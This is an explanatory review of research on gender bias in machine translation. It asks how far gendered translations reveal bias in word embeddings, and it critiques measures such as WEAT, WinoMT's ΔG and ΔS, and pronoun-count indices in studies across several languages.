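# Machine translation as a test of gender bias in word embeddings, and the problem of translation errors

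## Gender in translation, word embeddings and the inference between them

Over more than a decade, researchers have repeatedly found that machine translation turns doctors into men and nurses into women, whether or not the source text gives a reason. Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues (2025), in *A decade of gender bias in machine translation*, entered the Finnish sentences "Hän on lääkäri. Hän on sairaanhoitaja" into DeepL and Google Translate in February 2025. Both services returned "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." The Finnish pronoun *hän* has no gender, so the "he" and the "she" came from the translation systems.

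Many researchers take such output as a sign of social bias, and some trace the bias to word embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words. But other faults can produce the same translation. How much a gendered translation reveals about embeddings depends on how the two languages mark gender, how the system translates from one to the other, and what else could have gone wrong.

### How languages mark gender

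*Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Savoldi et al., 2021) divides languages into three groups. Genderless languages, such as Finnish and Turkish, express gender only in a few word pairs, mostly for kin (*sisko*, sister; *veli*, brother). Notional gender languages, such as English, also have gendered pronouns and a few gendered nouns such as "actress". In grammatical gender languages, such as Spanish, Italian and Arabic, every noun belongs to a class, usually masculine or feminine, and articles, adjectives and sometimes verbs must agree with it. "She is a good friend" is *O iyi bir arkadaş* in Turkish, which doesn't show that the friend is a woman. In Spanish it is *Ella es una buena amiga*, and every word except *es* would change if the friend were a man.

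The grammatical gender of nouns for things is arbitrary. The moon, for example, is masculine in German and feminine in French. *ConGA* (2026), a set of guidelines for annotating gender in translations, therefore treats inanimate nouns as useless for evaluating social bias. For people, grammatical gender normally follows the person's gender, which a translator may not know. "The professor helped the kid" has four ordinary Spanish translations, since either person can be male or female. Daphne du Maurier never gives the gender of the cook in *Rebecca*, so human translators into five languages with grammatical gender each had to make the cook a man or a woman. In translation into English, the problem is choosing the pronoun. Hungarian *ő egy mérnök* can mean "he is an engineer" or "she is an engineer", and *Translate With Care* (2025) describes the same ambiguity in Turkish, Persian and Indonesian.

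Italian grammar prescribes an "inclusive masculine", so a masculine noun for a person of unknown gender may simply follow this rule. *Identifying Gender Stereotypes and Biases in Automated Translation from English to Italian* (Mohammadi, 2025) describes the rule as still controversial.

Other sentences do indicate which gender the translation should use. In "The mechanic called to inform someone that she had completed the repair," the person who completed the repair is presumably the mechanic, so "she" is a gender cue, a word that identifies the mechanic's gender, and the Italian should begin *La meccanica*. A system might instead write *Il meccanico ha chiamato per informare qualcuno che aveva completato la riparazione*. Italian usually drops subject pronouns, so nothing in this translation corresponds to "she", and the only words that indicate the mechanic's gender, *Il meccanico*, give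 the wrong one.

### Inside a translation model

The encoder-decoder model was the standard design for neural machine translation before large language models. Its encoder splits the English sentence into words or word pieces and looks each one up in a table. The table holds one embedding per piece, so the entry for "mechanic" is the same in every sentence. Each encoder layer then uses a mechanism called attention to recompute the vector at each position as a weighted mixture of information from all positions. After the last layer, the vector at "mechanic" can carry the information that a later "she" refers to the same person.

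The decoder writes the Italian one piece at a time. It looks up the pieces it has already written in a second table, combines them with the encoder's vectors, and arrives at a vector *h* for the next position. A third table holds an output embedding *e* for every piece in the vocabulary. The softmax, the last step, turns the match between *h* and each output embedding into a probability:

$$P(v) = \frac{\exp(h \cdot e_v)}{\sum_u \exp(h \cdot e_u)}$$

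*Applying Intrinsic Debiasing on Downstream Tasks* (2024), which studies how removing gender from embeddings affects translations, treats a translation model's three embedding tables as separate places to intervene. The phrase "the embeddings" is therefore ambiguous for a translation model. A masculine lean in the encoder's embedding for "mechanic" does no harm if later layers take account of "she" elsewhere in the sentence. Even without that lean, the translation can still be wrong if the decoder favours *il* over *la* at the start of a sentence, because the article comes first and the noun has to agree with it.

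Most large language models are decoder-only, meaning they have no separate encoder and work by continuing a text. To make such models translate, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, gave them an instruction to translate from English into Italian, then the English sentence, then the label "Italian:", so that the likeliest continuation was a translation. Savoldi and colleagues explain in the 2025 review that these models learn mostly from text in single languages, whereas dedicated translation models learn from large collections of paired sentences. In the usual decoder-only design, each position draws only on earlier ones. "Mechanic" comes before "she", so the vector at "mechanic" cannot contain the gender cue. The model has to get the cue from a later position when it computes *il* or *la*.

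### Gender in the geometry of words

Word embeddings assign similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) examined a widely used set of embeddings, which has a 300-number vector for each of three million words and phrases from Google News. Differences between vectors can represent relations between words. The difference between "woman" and "man" is roughly the same as the difference between "queen" and "king", or between "homemaker" and "computer programmer". When the researchers ranked occupations along the direction from "he" to "she", "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were at the female extreme, and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" were at the male extreme.

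Bolukbasi and colleagues count a word's being closer to one gender as bias only when its definition leaves gender open. "Brother" is closer to "man" than to "woman" by definition, so this is not bias, whereas an unbiased "nurse" would be equally far from "he" and "she". These associations do not simply reflect how often word pairs occur. "Male nurse" is several times more frequent in text than "female nurse", because writers mention what is unusual, yet the vector for "nurse" lies on the female side. Bolukbasi and colleagues also warned that applications could amplify these associations, using the example of a hypothetical search engine that ranks John's page above Mary's on a query about computer science.

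The most common measure of embedding bias is the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, which in its standard form goes back to a 2017 paper. In it Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted a psychological test that times how fast people pair concepts. WEAT takes two equal-sized sets of target words, say *X* (programmer, engineer, scientist) and *Y* (nurse, teacher, librarian), and two sets of attribute words, *A* (man, male) and *B* (woman, female). For a single word *w*, the association is

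$$s(w,A,B) = \mathrm{mean}_{a \in A}\cos(\vec{w},\vec{a}) - \mathrm{mean}_{b \in B}\cos(\vec{w},\vec{b})$$

where the cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The test statistic is the sum of these values over *X* minus the sum over *Y*. For the p-value, one splits the pooled target words into two equal halves in every possible way and counts how often the statistic comes out larger than the observed one. The effect size is

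$$d = \frac{\mathrm{mean}_{x \in X}\,s(x,A,B) - \mathrm{mean}_{y \in Y}\,s(y,A,B)}{\mathrm{std\text{-}dev}_{w \in X \cup Y}\,s(w,A,B)}$$

and its maximum is 2. On embeddings from 840 billion words of web text, male against female names gave an effect of 1.81 for career against family words, and science against arts words gave 1.24 for male against female terms.

Two properties of the formula matter for translation. It compares *X* with *Y*, so an embedding in which every occupation leaned towards "man" to the same degree would score zero. It also divides by the spread of the associations, so a small but consistent difference can give a large *d*. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof by other researchers that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

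It is also debatable whether the lean is an error. Caliskan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between how strongly 50 occupation words were associated with women and the share of women in those jobs in the United States in 2015, so the vectors largely reflect the labour market. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) made a related point in an earlier version of the paper, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*: if "programmer" lies closer to "man" than to "woman", that "suggests (but is far from conclusive of)" a stereotype.

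### The inference, forwards and backwards

The argument from word embeddings to translation is that people write more about male mechanics than female ones, embeddings absorb the association, and a translation system that uses those embeddings reproduces it. Caliskan and colleagues offered translation as a visible case. Google Translate rendered the Turkish *O bir doktor. O bir hemşire* as "He is a doctor. She is a nurse", and did the same from Finnish, Estonian, Hungarian and Persian.

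But these are two separate observations. They measured one set of embeddings and looked at the output of a different system, without examining any embeddings inside it. They also presented the example as one of statistical machine translation, an older technique that relies largely on phrase counts and can work without embeddings. Similar training text could explain both findings without one having caused the other.

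Backwards, the argument starts from the translation and concludes that the model, or its embeddings, must hold a social bias. Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, drew the broader of these conclusions: from the errors of six systems they inferred that the systems translate by stereotype rather than by context. As a matter of logic the step does not go through unaided. That biased embeddings would yield *il meccanico* does not mean that *il meccanico* came from biased embeddings. Its worth as evidence depends on how likely the same output would be without them. Write *E* for the masculine mechanic and *B* for biased embeddings:

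$$\frac{P(B \mid E)}{P(\neg B \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid B)}{P(E \mid \neg B)} \times \frac{P(B)}{P(\neg B)}$$

If *il meccanico* is nearly as probable without biased embeddings as with them, the first fraction on the right is close to 1, and the translation is very weak evidence that the embeddings are biased. We also cannot assume that a biased embedding makes an application biased. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) found no reliable correlation between embedding bias and application bias in tasks other than translation.

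### What could produce *il meccanico*

One possible explanation is stereotype reliance, in which the system picks the masculine because people associate mechanics with men and the "she" does not outweigh that association. If so, the system should also translate a male nurse with a feminine noun. Manna and colleagues show an error of this kind from ChatGPT in September 2025, when it translated a housekeeper referred to as "he" in the English sentence as the feminine *la governante*.

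A system that uses masculine forms for every occupation would also translate "mechanic" as masculine, and it would translate a male nurse correctly only by luck. Because a stereotype and a masculine default both produce a masculine mechanic, distinguishing them requires occupations for which they produce different translations, such as "nurse".

The error may also come from coreference resolution, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. The system may link "she" to "someone", or to nobody. Stanovsky and colleagues report a Spanish translation by Google Translate in which a baker is masculine, *el panadero*, while the pronoun for the same baker is *ella*, "she". This looks like a failure to link the pronoun to the noun, although a strong preference for *panadero* could produce the same result. A missing link also does not by itself make the noun masculine. Without the pronoun as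 a cue, the system must still choose between *il* and *la*, and it will rely on a default or a stereotype. Failed coreference is therefore more a complement to the first two explanations than an alternative to them.

The feminine form may also be rare or missing. Spanish *sastre* (tailor) and French *soldat* (soldier) have no feminine inflection, according to Stanovsky and colleagues, and Mohammadi notes that Italian until recently had no feminine words for higher professional positions. *La meccanica* exists, but it is also the name of a branch of physics. A system could correctly connect "she" with the mechanic and still assign a higher probability to the more common *meccanico*. Manna and colleagues found that two of their three models never produced *la meccanica* for a mechanic, which is consistent with every explanation so far. The shortage of feminine forms has social causes, but it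 reflects Italian usage and doesn't by itself show that a model associates mechanics with men.

Last, the evaluation software may have recorded a masculine mechanic that isn't in the translation. Researchers who test thousands of sentences use one program to match the English noun to a word in the translation and another to determine that word's gender, and both make mistakes. The shortened article *l'* in French and Italian is used for both genders, and Hebrew without vowel marks spells the words for a male and a female baker the same way. On WinoMT, a standard set of 3,888 English test sentences, the software found no gender in 9.4 to 12.8 percent of the translations by Manna and colleagues' models, and the usual procedure counts every such case as an error.

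### Three meanings of "bias"

Some of the disagreement over these explanations is about the meaning of "bias". Caliskan and colleagues use the word neutrally, for any prior information a learner brings to a task. In work on translation it has at least three narrower meanings: reliance on stereotypes, a masculine default, and unequal accuracy, where a system gets women's gender wrong more often than men's. In their 2021 survey, Savoldi and colleagues connect unequal accuracy to quality of service, because a woman who runs her biography through a translator has to spend time correcting masculine forms, while a man does not. *What the Harm?* (2024) also treats translation as a resource and such errors as unequal access to it.

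The three can easily diverge. A system that translates everyone as masculine shows no occupational stereotyping. One that makes every nurse female and every mechanic male, regardless of pronouns, relies entirely on stereotypes, but on a balanced set of sentences it gets the gender right equally often for women and men.

Unlike the other two, unequal accuracy is defined without reference to its cause, so a simple lack of competence can count as bias. The usual measures of competence are little help in detecting it. COMET is a trained model that estimates how good a human judge would find the translation. BLEU scores a translation by the word sequences it shares with a human reference translation, so it treats *il meccanico* for *la meccanica* like any other two wrong words.

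Suppose a system follows the pronoun correctly in a share *r* of sentences, equally often for "he" and "she", and in the rest falls back on the masculine with probability *m*, whatever the occupation. Its accuracy is then *r* + (1 − *r*)*m* for men and *r* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *m*) for women, and the gap between them is

$$(1-r)(2m-1)$$

If the system tracks the pronoun 60 percent of the time (*r* = 0.6) and otherwise chooses the masculine 90 percent of the time (*m* = 0.9), it gets the gender right for 96 percent of the men and 64 percent of the women. This gap requires both tracking failures and a masculine default, but no stereotypes. Raising *r* to 0.9 shrinks it from 32 points to 8, with *m* unchanged. The system loses track of "he" as often as "she", but the default usually gives the correct gender for "he".

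## Translations of sentences that leave gender open

The Turkish sentence *O bir doktor* contains no gender cue, so "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" are both correct translations. Failed coreference cannot explain why a system writes "he", because the sentence has no gendered pronoun to overlook or link to the wrong person. Since either pronoun is correct, researchers cannot score the choice as right or wrong. They instead translate many sentences of this kind and count the pronouns.

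When Caliskan and colleagues translated gender-neutral Turkish sentences about a doctor and a nurse into English, Spanish, Portuguese, Russian, German and French, the translations used stereotyped genders. *Biased bots*, a Princeton University news release on the study, presents such translations as a harmful result of learned bias about occupations.

Two occupations are weak evidence for that. In the 2016 draft, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues described a larger test, using the 50 occupation words that they also compared with US labour statistics. Google Translate used "he" for most of them and "she" for about a quarter. They wrote that the gender association of the word vectors "almost perfectly predicts" the pronoun, but gave no figure for the fit, and the 2017 version leaves the test out. The vectors did not come from Google Translate. They also matched women's share of each job so closely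 that the labour statistics might have predicted the pronouns nearly as well.

Which occupations get "she" is also a separate question from how many do. A system could rank occupations from mechanic to nurse exactly as the embeddings do and still write "she" for half of them, a quarter or none, depending on how strongly other factors favour "he". Such a ranking is evidence that the system relies on stereotypes, and if it writes "she" only for occupations near the nurse end, that is evidence of a masculine default as well.

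### A thousand occupations in twelve languages

Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018), in *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, put 1,019 occupations from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics into short sentences in 12 languages, such as the Hungarian *ő egy …* ("he/she is a …"). Google Translate's English translations had a male pronoun in 58.9 percent of cases, a female one in 11.8 percent and a neutral one in 15.9 percent. In the remaining 13 percent or so, the researchers could not extract a pronoun.

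Prates and colleagues tested whether the output only mirrors the workforce and rejected that explanation. Women held 35.9 percent of the jobs on average across the occupations, about three times the share of female pronouns in the translations. Part of that gap comes from the neutral and unreadable translations. Of the sentences translated with "he" or "she", 16.6 percent had "she", still less than half of women's share of the jobs. A more serious problem with the comparison is that a translator that gives one answer per sentence cannot reproduce a proportion. If every occupation were 36 percent female and the translator always chose the majority gender, it would never write "she".

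Prates and colleagues also report no correlation between women's share of a job and the frequency of female pronouns, but their own figures suggest there is one, at least across groups of occupations. "She" appeared in 25.0 percent of the sentences about healthcare support, where 87.1 percent of US workers were women, and in 2.3 percent of those about architecture and engineering, where 16.2 percent were. Across all 22 occupational categories, the share of sentences with "she" and the share of workers who were women correlate at about 0.75. Averages hide differences between individual occupations, but a uniform masculine default would not produce this pattern. Stereotypes alone would not produce it either, because even in healthcare support male pronouns (43.8 percent) were more common than female ones (25.0 percent).

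The results also varied widely with the source language, although the occupations and the target language stayed the same:

| Source language | Male (%) | Female (%) | Neutral (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malay | 88.4 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| Japanese | 66.9 | 0.0 | 24.4 |
| Turkish | 62.8 | 2.7 | 18.7 |
| Hungarian | 58.3 | 34.3 | 0.0 |
| Finnish | 56.6 | 34.4 | 0.0 |
| Basque | 5.5 | 0.4 | 58.6 |

"She" was about twelve times as common in translations from Hungarian as in those from Turkish, a difference that an English-language association between engineers and men cannot explain. The sentence templates account for some of the variation, since the Basque one has no pronoun and the Japanese one begins with "that person". Some source words may not have been gender-neutral either. Google Translate rendered one of the paper's examples, *ő egy ápolónő*, as "she's a nurse", which is correct because *ápolónő*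 ends in *nő*, the Hungarian word for "woman".

A smaller test with 21 adjectives provides weak evidence at most. "Shy" was translated as female more often than male, but the percentages represent only four female translations and three male ones.

### An index for Korean

Cho, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Gender Bias in Translation of Gender-neutral Pronouns*, built a Korean test set from 735 occupations and 324 positive or negative descriptions of a person. They combined each item with an informal pronoun (*kyay*) or a formal expression (*ku salam*, "the person"), and with or without a polite ending, which makes 4,236 sentences. For any set of sentences *S*, they scored a translator by

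$$P_S = \sqrt{p_w\,p_m + p_n}$$

where *p_w*, *p_m* and *p_n* are the shares of female, male and neutral translations. A score of 1 means that every translation is neutral, and 0 means that all are male or all are female. The overall index is the average over seven overlapping sets, so higher is better.

On the occupation sentences, Google Translate had *p_w* = 0.0690 and *p_n* = 0.0006, which leaves *p_m* = 0.9304. The product of *p_w* and *p_m* is 0.0642. Adding *p_n* and taking the square root gives a score of about 0.255. The score would have been 0.5 if Google Translate had used "he" and "she" equally often and nothing neutral.

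The index cannot distinguish an even-handed translator from a thoroughly stereotyped one, because its formula uses only totals. A translator that made every nurse female and every engineer male would also score 0.5 on a list with equal numbers of stereotypically female and male jobs. Cho and colleagues recognised this problem and separated bias due to the volume of male references in training text from bias due to social prejudice. They warned that the second can raise the score by offsetting the first.

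When Cho and colleagues compared three translation services, the one with the best average score also made the choices that looked most like stereotypes. Google Translate averaged 0.299, ahead of Naver Papago at 0.250 and Kakao at 0.118, but in the translations they read, it made engineers and professors male and hairdressers and fashion designers female. Papago often made researchers and engineers female and people in cooking jobs male, and they suspected that Naver had adjusted the system by hand. Kakao wrote "he" for nearly everyone.

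### What an unbiased translator would write

Cho and colleagues took an equal split or neutral wording as the ideal for sentences without context. Farkas and Németh (2020), in *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, instead asked for a translator that reflects the world as closely as one answer per sentence allows. If 60 percent of the people in an occupation are women, the best such a translator can do is write "she". It then misrepresents the 40 percent who are men, so its error *E_o* is 40. A translator that writes "he" has an error *E_t* of 60. The bias score is the excess over the unavoidable error:

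$$B = \frac{E_t - E_o}{E_o}$$

Here *B* is (60 − 40)/40 = 0.5, and it is 0 whenever the translator picks the majority gender. *B* can be very large for segregated jobs, because the unavoidable error it divides by is close to zero. The highest value Farkas and Németh found was 173, while the median among biased translations was about 1.

Researchers ran 742 Hungarian occupations through Google Translate in April 2020, after removing job titles that specify a gender. Google Translate wrote "he" for 79 percent. Judged by the Hungarian census, 35 percent of the occupations got the wrong pronoun. Google Translate wrote "he" for 67 percent of the jobs held mostly by women, but "she" for only 14 percent of those held mostly by men. Judged by US labour statistics, which covered fewer occupations, the overall error rate was 44 percent.

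The census figures imply that women were the majority in roughly 40 percent of the occupations, so a translator that always wrote "he" would have been wrong about 40 percent of the time, not much worse than Google Translate. Judged against the US statistics, it would have done about as well as Google Translate.

Farkas and Németh's third point of comparison was public opinion. In a representative survey of 1,000 Hungarian adults, about 200 people rated each of 100 occupations on a six-point scale from very masculine to very feminine. Google Translate's output differed from the majority perception for 20 of these occupations and from the census for 30. The two standards differ because few people rated the occupations by the actual proportions of men and women. Only 20 percent of respondents said they had done so, and most of the others had thought of the personality traits or physical abilities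 that the job requires.

Farkas and Németh find the closer match with opinion plausible, since a translator learns from texts, and texts contain people's perceptions rather than census figures. But a masculine default could also explain it. Google Translate wrote "he" for 17 occupations that respondents saw as feminine. These were half of all such occupations, so respondents saw only about a third of the list as feminine, although Farkas and Németh had tried to choose equal numbers of male-dominated and female-dominated jobs. A translator that defaults to "he" agrees better with whichever standard has fewer feminine jobs, whether or not it has learned anything about how people see them.

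### The same occupation in different words

Rewording a sentence can greatly change how often it gets a female translation, even when the occupation stays the same. It should make little difference if the embedding of "doctor" or "hairdresser" determined the pronoun. Google Translate produced female translations for 20 percent of Cho and colleagues' sentences with the informal Korean pronoun, but for none with the formal expression and the same occupations and descriptions. Papago's share fell from 19 percent to 0.1 percent. Cho and colleagues suggest that formal writing, such as news and technical reports, refers mostly to men.

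Translations from Hungarian show the same sensitivity on a smaller scale. Farkas and Németh found that starting the sentence with a capital letter or leaving out the optional article *egy* could change the pronoun for a doctor. Adding "good" before the occupation reduced the share of "she" from 21 to 16 percent, and adding "very bad" reduced it to 9 percent. Praise and criticism both moved translations towards "he", and almost none moved towards "she".

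For a neural system of the kind described earlier, the softmax formula shows where such changes enter. When the next word is a choice between "she" and "he", the formula reduces to

$$\log\frac{P(\text{she})}{P(\text{he})} = h \cdot (e_{\text{she}} - e_{\text{he}})$$

The two output embeddings are the same in every sentence, but the vector *h* depends on the whole source sentence, including its level of formality, punctuation and adjectives. Rewording the sentence can therefore change the pronoun by changing *h*, and the occupation's embedding is only one of many contributions to *h*. Cho and colleagues report that Google Translate rendered a Korean sentence about someone menstruating as "He's on a period." Word embeddings would presumably place menstruation near women, so the preference for "he" seems to have overridden that association.

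None of this shows that the embeddings are unbiased. Within a fixed template only the occupation changes, so when hairdressers get "she" and engineers get "he", the difference must come from the occupation word. The association between occupation and gender may be in the source embedding, in later layers or in the decoder, and we can't tell which by counting pronouns. The overall surplus of "he" is even weaker evidence of bias in the embeddings, because it could come from the frequency of male words in training text alone, which is how Farkas and Németh explain it.

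### Two translations instead of one

A company can also change the pronouns in its translations without changing the embeddings. In December 2018 Google Translate began to show a feminine and a masculine translation side by side. *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate* (Kuczmarski, 2018) announced the feature for sentences from Turkish into English and for single words from English into French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. Google Translate then translated the Turkish sentence *O bir doktor* as both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor".

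Google's first system for showing both feminine and masculine translations detected gender-neutral queries and then generated the two translations separately. It failed to show both for up to 40 percent of eligible queries, often because the translations differed in more than gender. *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2020) describes the system that replaced it. The new system first translates as usual. If the translation specifies a gender that the source doesn't, a second model rewrites it in the other gender, and a final check confirms that nothing else has changed. Google used this method to add paired translations from Finnish, Hungarian and Persian into English, and to replace the earlier system for Turkish. It released paired translations from English into Spanish at the same time, but these used the original approach.

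Johnson defines bias as choosing a gender when the source leaves it unspecified. Johnson reports that the new method reduced this bias in the queries it covered by at least 90 percent for Finnish, Hungarian and Persian, and by 95 percent for Turkish. The method still begins with an ordinary translation, and the embeddings used for it can be as biased as before, so balanced output is not evidence that the embeddings are unbiased.

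The feature also determines what researchers can observe. Farkas and Németh got single pronouns from Hungarian in 2020 because they used document translation, which did not offer pairs of translations. Inputs of several sentences did not produce pairs either, and Johnson named documents as the next goal. That limit may still apply. When Google Translate used "he" for a doctor and "she" for a nurse in a translation from Finnish in February 2025, the input was two sentences.

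### Basque into Spanish and French

The most recent evidence on a genderless language comes from Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026), in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*. They translated WinoMT into Basque, corrected the sentences by hand and removed duplicates, because English sentences that differ only in "he" or "she" become identical in Basque. The resulting benchmark, WinoMTeus, has 1,827 sentences. Fifteen systems translated them, including GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4, Google Translate and several Basque services. Claude Sonnet 4 then extracted the occupations from the translations, with 95.5 percent accuracy in a manual check of 100 sentences. The article or noun ending showed the gender of each occupation.

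Murillo and colleagues compared the share of feminine translations for each occupation with figures from the Basque public employment service. For Spanish, the correlation was 0.49 for GPT-5, 0.44 for the open translation model NLLB-200, 0.39 for Google Translate and 0.19 for Claude Sonnet 4. The correlations for French were mostly lower. So the systems varied gender by occupation, partly in line with the labour market, rather than following a fixed masculine rule.

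A low correlation is harder to interpret. It could mean that a model relies less on stereotypes, defaults more strongly to the masculine or understands Basque poorly. A model that misunderstands the Basque word for an occupation cannot apply the stereotype associated with it. This may explain why the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had a correlation of 0.22, while Latxa, a version of the same model adapted to Basque, had 0.41.

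All the systems overused masculine forms. Murillo and colleagues measured this by dividing the share of masculine translations by men's share of workers in the job and subtracting 1. Housekeepers, 96.5 percent of whom are women, had an average score of 23.4 in Spanish, which means roughly 85 percent of the translations were masculine. The scale exaggerates the overuse for jobs with few men, because even an equal split between masculine and feminine translations of "housekeeper" would score about 13.

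Like Italian, Spanish and French use the masculine for a person of unknown gender, so translating "housekeeper" with a masculine noun may be ordinary grammar. English has no such rule that applies to every noun, so a surplus of "he" in English is somewhat better evidence of bias than a surplus of masculine nouns in Spanish. Murillo and colleagues attribute the skew toward the masculine to this use of the masculine as a default and to the frequency of masculine forms in training data.

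Their other benchmark, FLORES+Gender, tests the opposite direction, translation into Basque. It has 363 Spanish and 155 English sentences in masculine and feminine versions, and measures how closely the Basque translation of each matches a human reference. Most differences were small and not statistically significant. The Basque service Batua did better on masculine sentences from Spanish, and NLLB-200 did better on feminine ones from English. The most consistent effect appeared where the Spanish masculine referred to people in general, as in *los parisinos* ("Parisians"). NLLB-200 and two Basque services, Itzuli and Elia, translated these sentences better than their feminine counterparts. This seems to reflect how common the masculine form is more than a stereotype about the people described.

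Models rarely overused feminine forms in WinoMTeus. Nurse was the only occupation that several models consistently translated with mostly feminine forms, and they did so only slightly more often than labour statistics would predict. A system used the feminine more than twice as often as expected in only ten cases, most of which involved mistranslations or ambiguous words. The highest score was for *ertzain*, a Basque police officer, which the translation model MADLAD-400 often rendered as *la Ertzaintza*, the grammatically feminine name of the police force.

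## Test sentences with one correct gender

When an English sentence contains a gender cue, researchers can mark its translation right or wrong instead of only counting pronouns. The standard set of such sentences is WinoMT, which Stanovsky and colleagues assembled in 2019 from two tests of coreference resolution, Winogender and WinoBias. Each sentence mentions two people by occupation or role and has a pronoun that refers to one of them. In "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation," "her" refers to the doctor, so the doctor is a woman. Human readers agree on whom the pronoun refers to roughly 95 percent of the time.

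### The WinoMT procedure

A system first translates all 3,888 sentences, for example into Spanish. An alignment program then estimates which Spanish words correspond to which English ones, matching "the doctor" to *el doctor*. Next, software for the target language identifies the gender of the match from its article or ending. (In Arabic a single letter, the *ta marbuta*, marks the feminine.) The last step compares this gender with the one the English pronoun requires. If the pronoun shows that the doctor is a woman, *el doctor* counts as an error because it is masculine. The gender of the other person in the sentence, such as a nurse, is unspecified and does not affect the score.

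Gender accuracy is the share of sentences in which the translated occupation has the correct gender. The other two scores are differences in F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

For women, precision is the share of feminine translations that should be feminine, and recall is the share of women whom the system translates with a feminine noun. ΔG is the F1 for men minus the F1 for women. ΔS is the F1 on sentences that match occupational stereotypes, such as a female nurse, minus the F1 on sentences that contradict them, such as a male receptionist. The stereotypes are based on US labour statistics. A system that translated everyone with a masculine noun would have perfect recall for men but a precision of only about half, so its ΔG would be about 67 points, not 100.

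Stanovsky and colleagues tested four commercial systems and two academic ones on up to eight languages. These scores from 2019 show how much the results varied:

| System | Target language | Gender accuracy (%) | ΔG | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | Spanish | 53.1 | 23.4 | 21.3 |
| Google Translate | French | 63.6 | 6.4 | 26.7 |
| Google Translate | Italian | 39.6 | 32.9 | 21.5 |
| Microsoft Translator | German | 74.1 | 0.0 | 30.2 |
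| Amazon Translate | Hebrew | 50.5 | 10.3 | 47.3 |
| SYSTRAN | Arabic | 47.0 | 49.4 | 5.3 |
| SYSTRAN | Ukrainian | 28.9 | 22.4 | 12.9 |

Two translation systems can both be called "biased" and have quite different faults. Microsoft's German translations had the highest accuracy of all and no advantage for men, but a large stereotype gap (ΔS). SYSTRAN's Arabic translations had a small stereotype gap, but their advantage for men (ΔG) was about three quarters of that of an all-masculine system.

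ΔS was positive for every system in every language, which a masculine default alone cannot explain. But across the 31 combinations of commercial system and language, ΔS correlates at about −0.7 with the score for favouring men, so the systems that favoured men most tended to show the smallest stereotype gaps.

Stanovsky and colleagues also added an adjective before the noun that the pronoun refers to, "handsome" for men and "pretty" for women. A phrase like "the pretty doctor" gives a second hint about gender right next to the noun. Google Translate's accuracy rose from 53.1 to 63.5 percent in Spanish, from 37.7 to 48.9 in Russian and from 38.4 to 42.9 in Ukrainian. The translation of one baker changed from *el panadero* to *la panadera bonita*, so the system could already produce the feminine noun.

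They took the improvement as a further sign of gender bias, reasoning that "pretty" counteracted the association between doctors and men. The improvement also fits a coreference failure, because the adjective indicates which of the two people is the woman. The test can't distinguish between these explanations. Even with the extra hint, more than a third of the Spanish translations still counted as wrong.

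### What the software gets wrong

To check the software, Stanovsky and colleagues had two native speakers label the gender in samples of 100 translations for each system and language. The software agreed with the speakers' labels 87 percent of the time on average, and the speakers agreed with each other 90 percent of the time. That is good agreement, but some of the measured gaps are smaller than the 13 percent disagreement rate between the software and the speakers.

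Random misreading would not create such gaps, though. If the program swapped masculine and feminine in 13 percent of cases regardless of the sentence, it would shrink a true gap by about a quarter. Errors that depend on the occupation are a bigger problem. French *soldat* has no feminine inflection, so a female soldier counts as an error even if the system understood the English. Since people associate soldiers with men, a word like this widens ΔS even if the model has no stereotype. Spanish *sastre* (tailor) has the opposite effect. *Gender Bias Evaluation in English-Portuguese Automated Translation Outputs* (Xu and Mendes, 2026) reproduces WinoMT's classification of occupations, which lists tailors as stereotypically female. Errors on female tailors therefore lower the system's score on sentences that match the stereotype.

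Translations in which the software detects no gender also count as errors, even when they are correct. For example, the Italian *l'analista* can refer to either a male or a female analyst.

WinoMT also contains 240 sentences with "they", which give no gender. The scoring seems to count all of them as errors. For all six models in the study by Manna and colleagues, overall accuracy is almost exactly 94 percent of the average of the scores for men and women, as it would be if all 240 were marked wrong. If so, a perfect system would score about 94 percent, and one that ignored every pronoun would score about 47 percent, because it would get half of the sentences about men and women right.

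Google Translate's accuracy of 39.6 percent for Italian and SYSTRAN's 28.9 percent for Ukrainian are lower than that. Neither stereotypes nor a masculine default can make accuracy lower than that of a system that ignores pronouns. The most likely reason for the low scores is that the software found no gender in many of the translations, including at least 15 percent of Google's Italian translations and nearly 40 percent of SYSTRAN's Ukrainian ones.

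### What a stereotype gap measures

A simple model, which is an illustration and comes from none of these studies, shows why ΔS is a poor measure of how strongly a system relies on stereotypes. It works like the earlier calculation for a masculine default. The system follows the gender cue with probability *c* and otherwise picks the stereotyped gender with probability *a*. Its overall accuracy is (1 + *c*)/2, and the gap between sentences that match the stereotype and those that contradict it is

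$$(1-c)(2a-1)$$

A system with *c* = 0.2 and *a* = 0.6 has an accuracy of 60 percent and a gap of 16 points. A second system with *c* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.9 has an accuracy of 80 percent and a gap of 32 points. The second system follows the cue three times as often, but its gap is twice as large because it chooses the stereotypical gender 90 percent of the time when it doesn't follow the cue.

A system that always uses masculine forms has a stereotype gap of zero. It scores 50 percent on the stereotypical sentences, where it is right about male mechanics and wrong about female nurses, and 50 percent on the others, where it is right about male nurses and wrong about female mechanics. A partial masculine default hides part of a stereotype gap in the same way, which may be why ΔG and ΔS moved in opposite directions in 2019.

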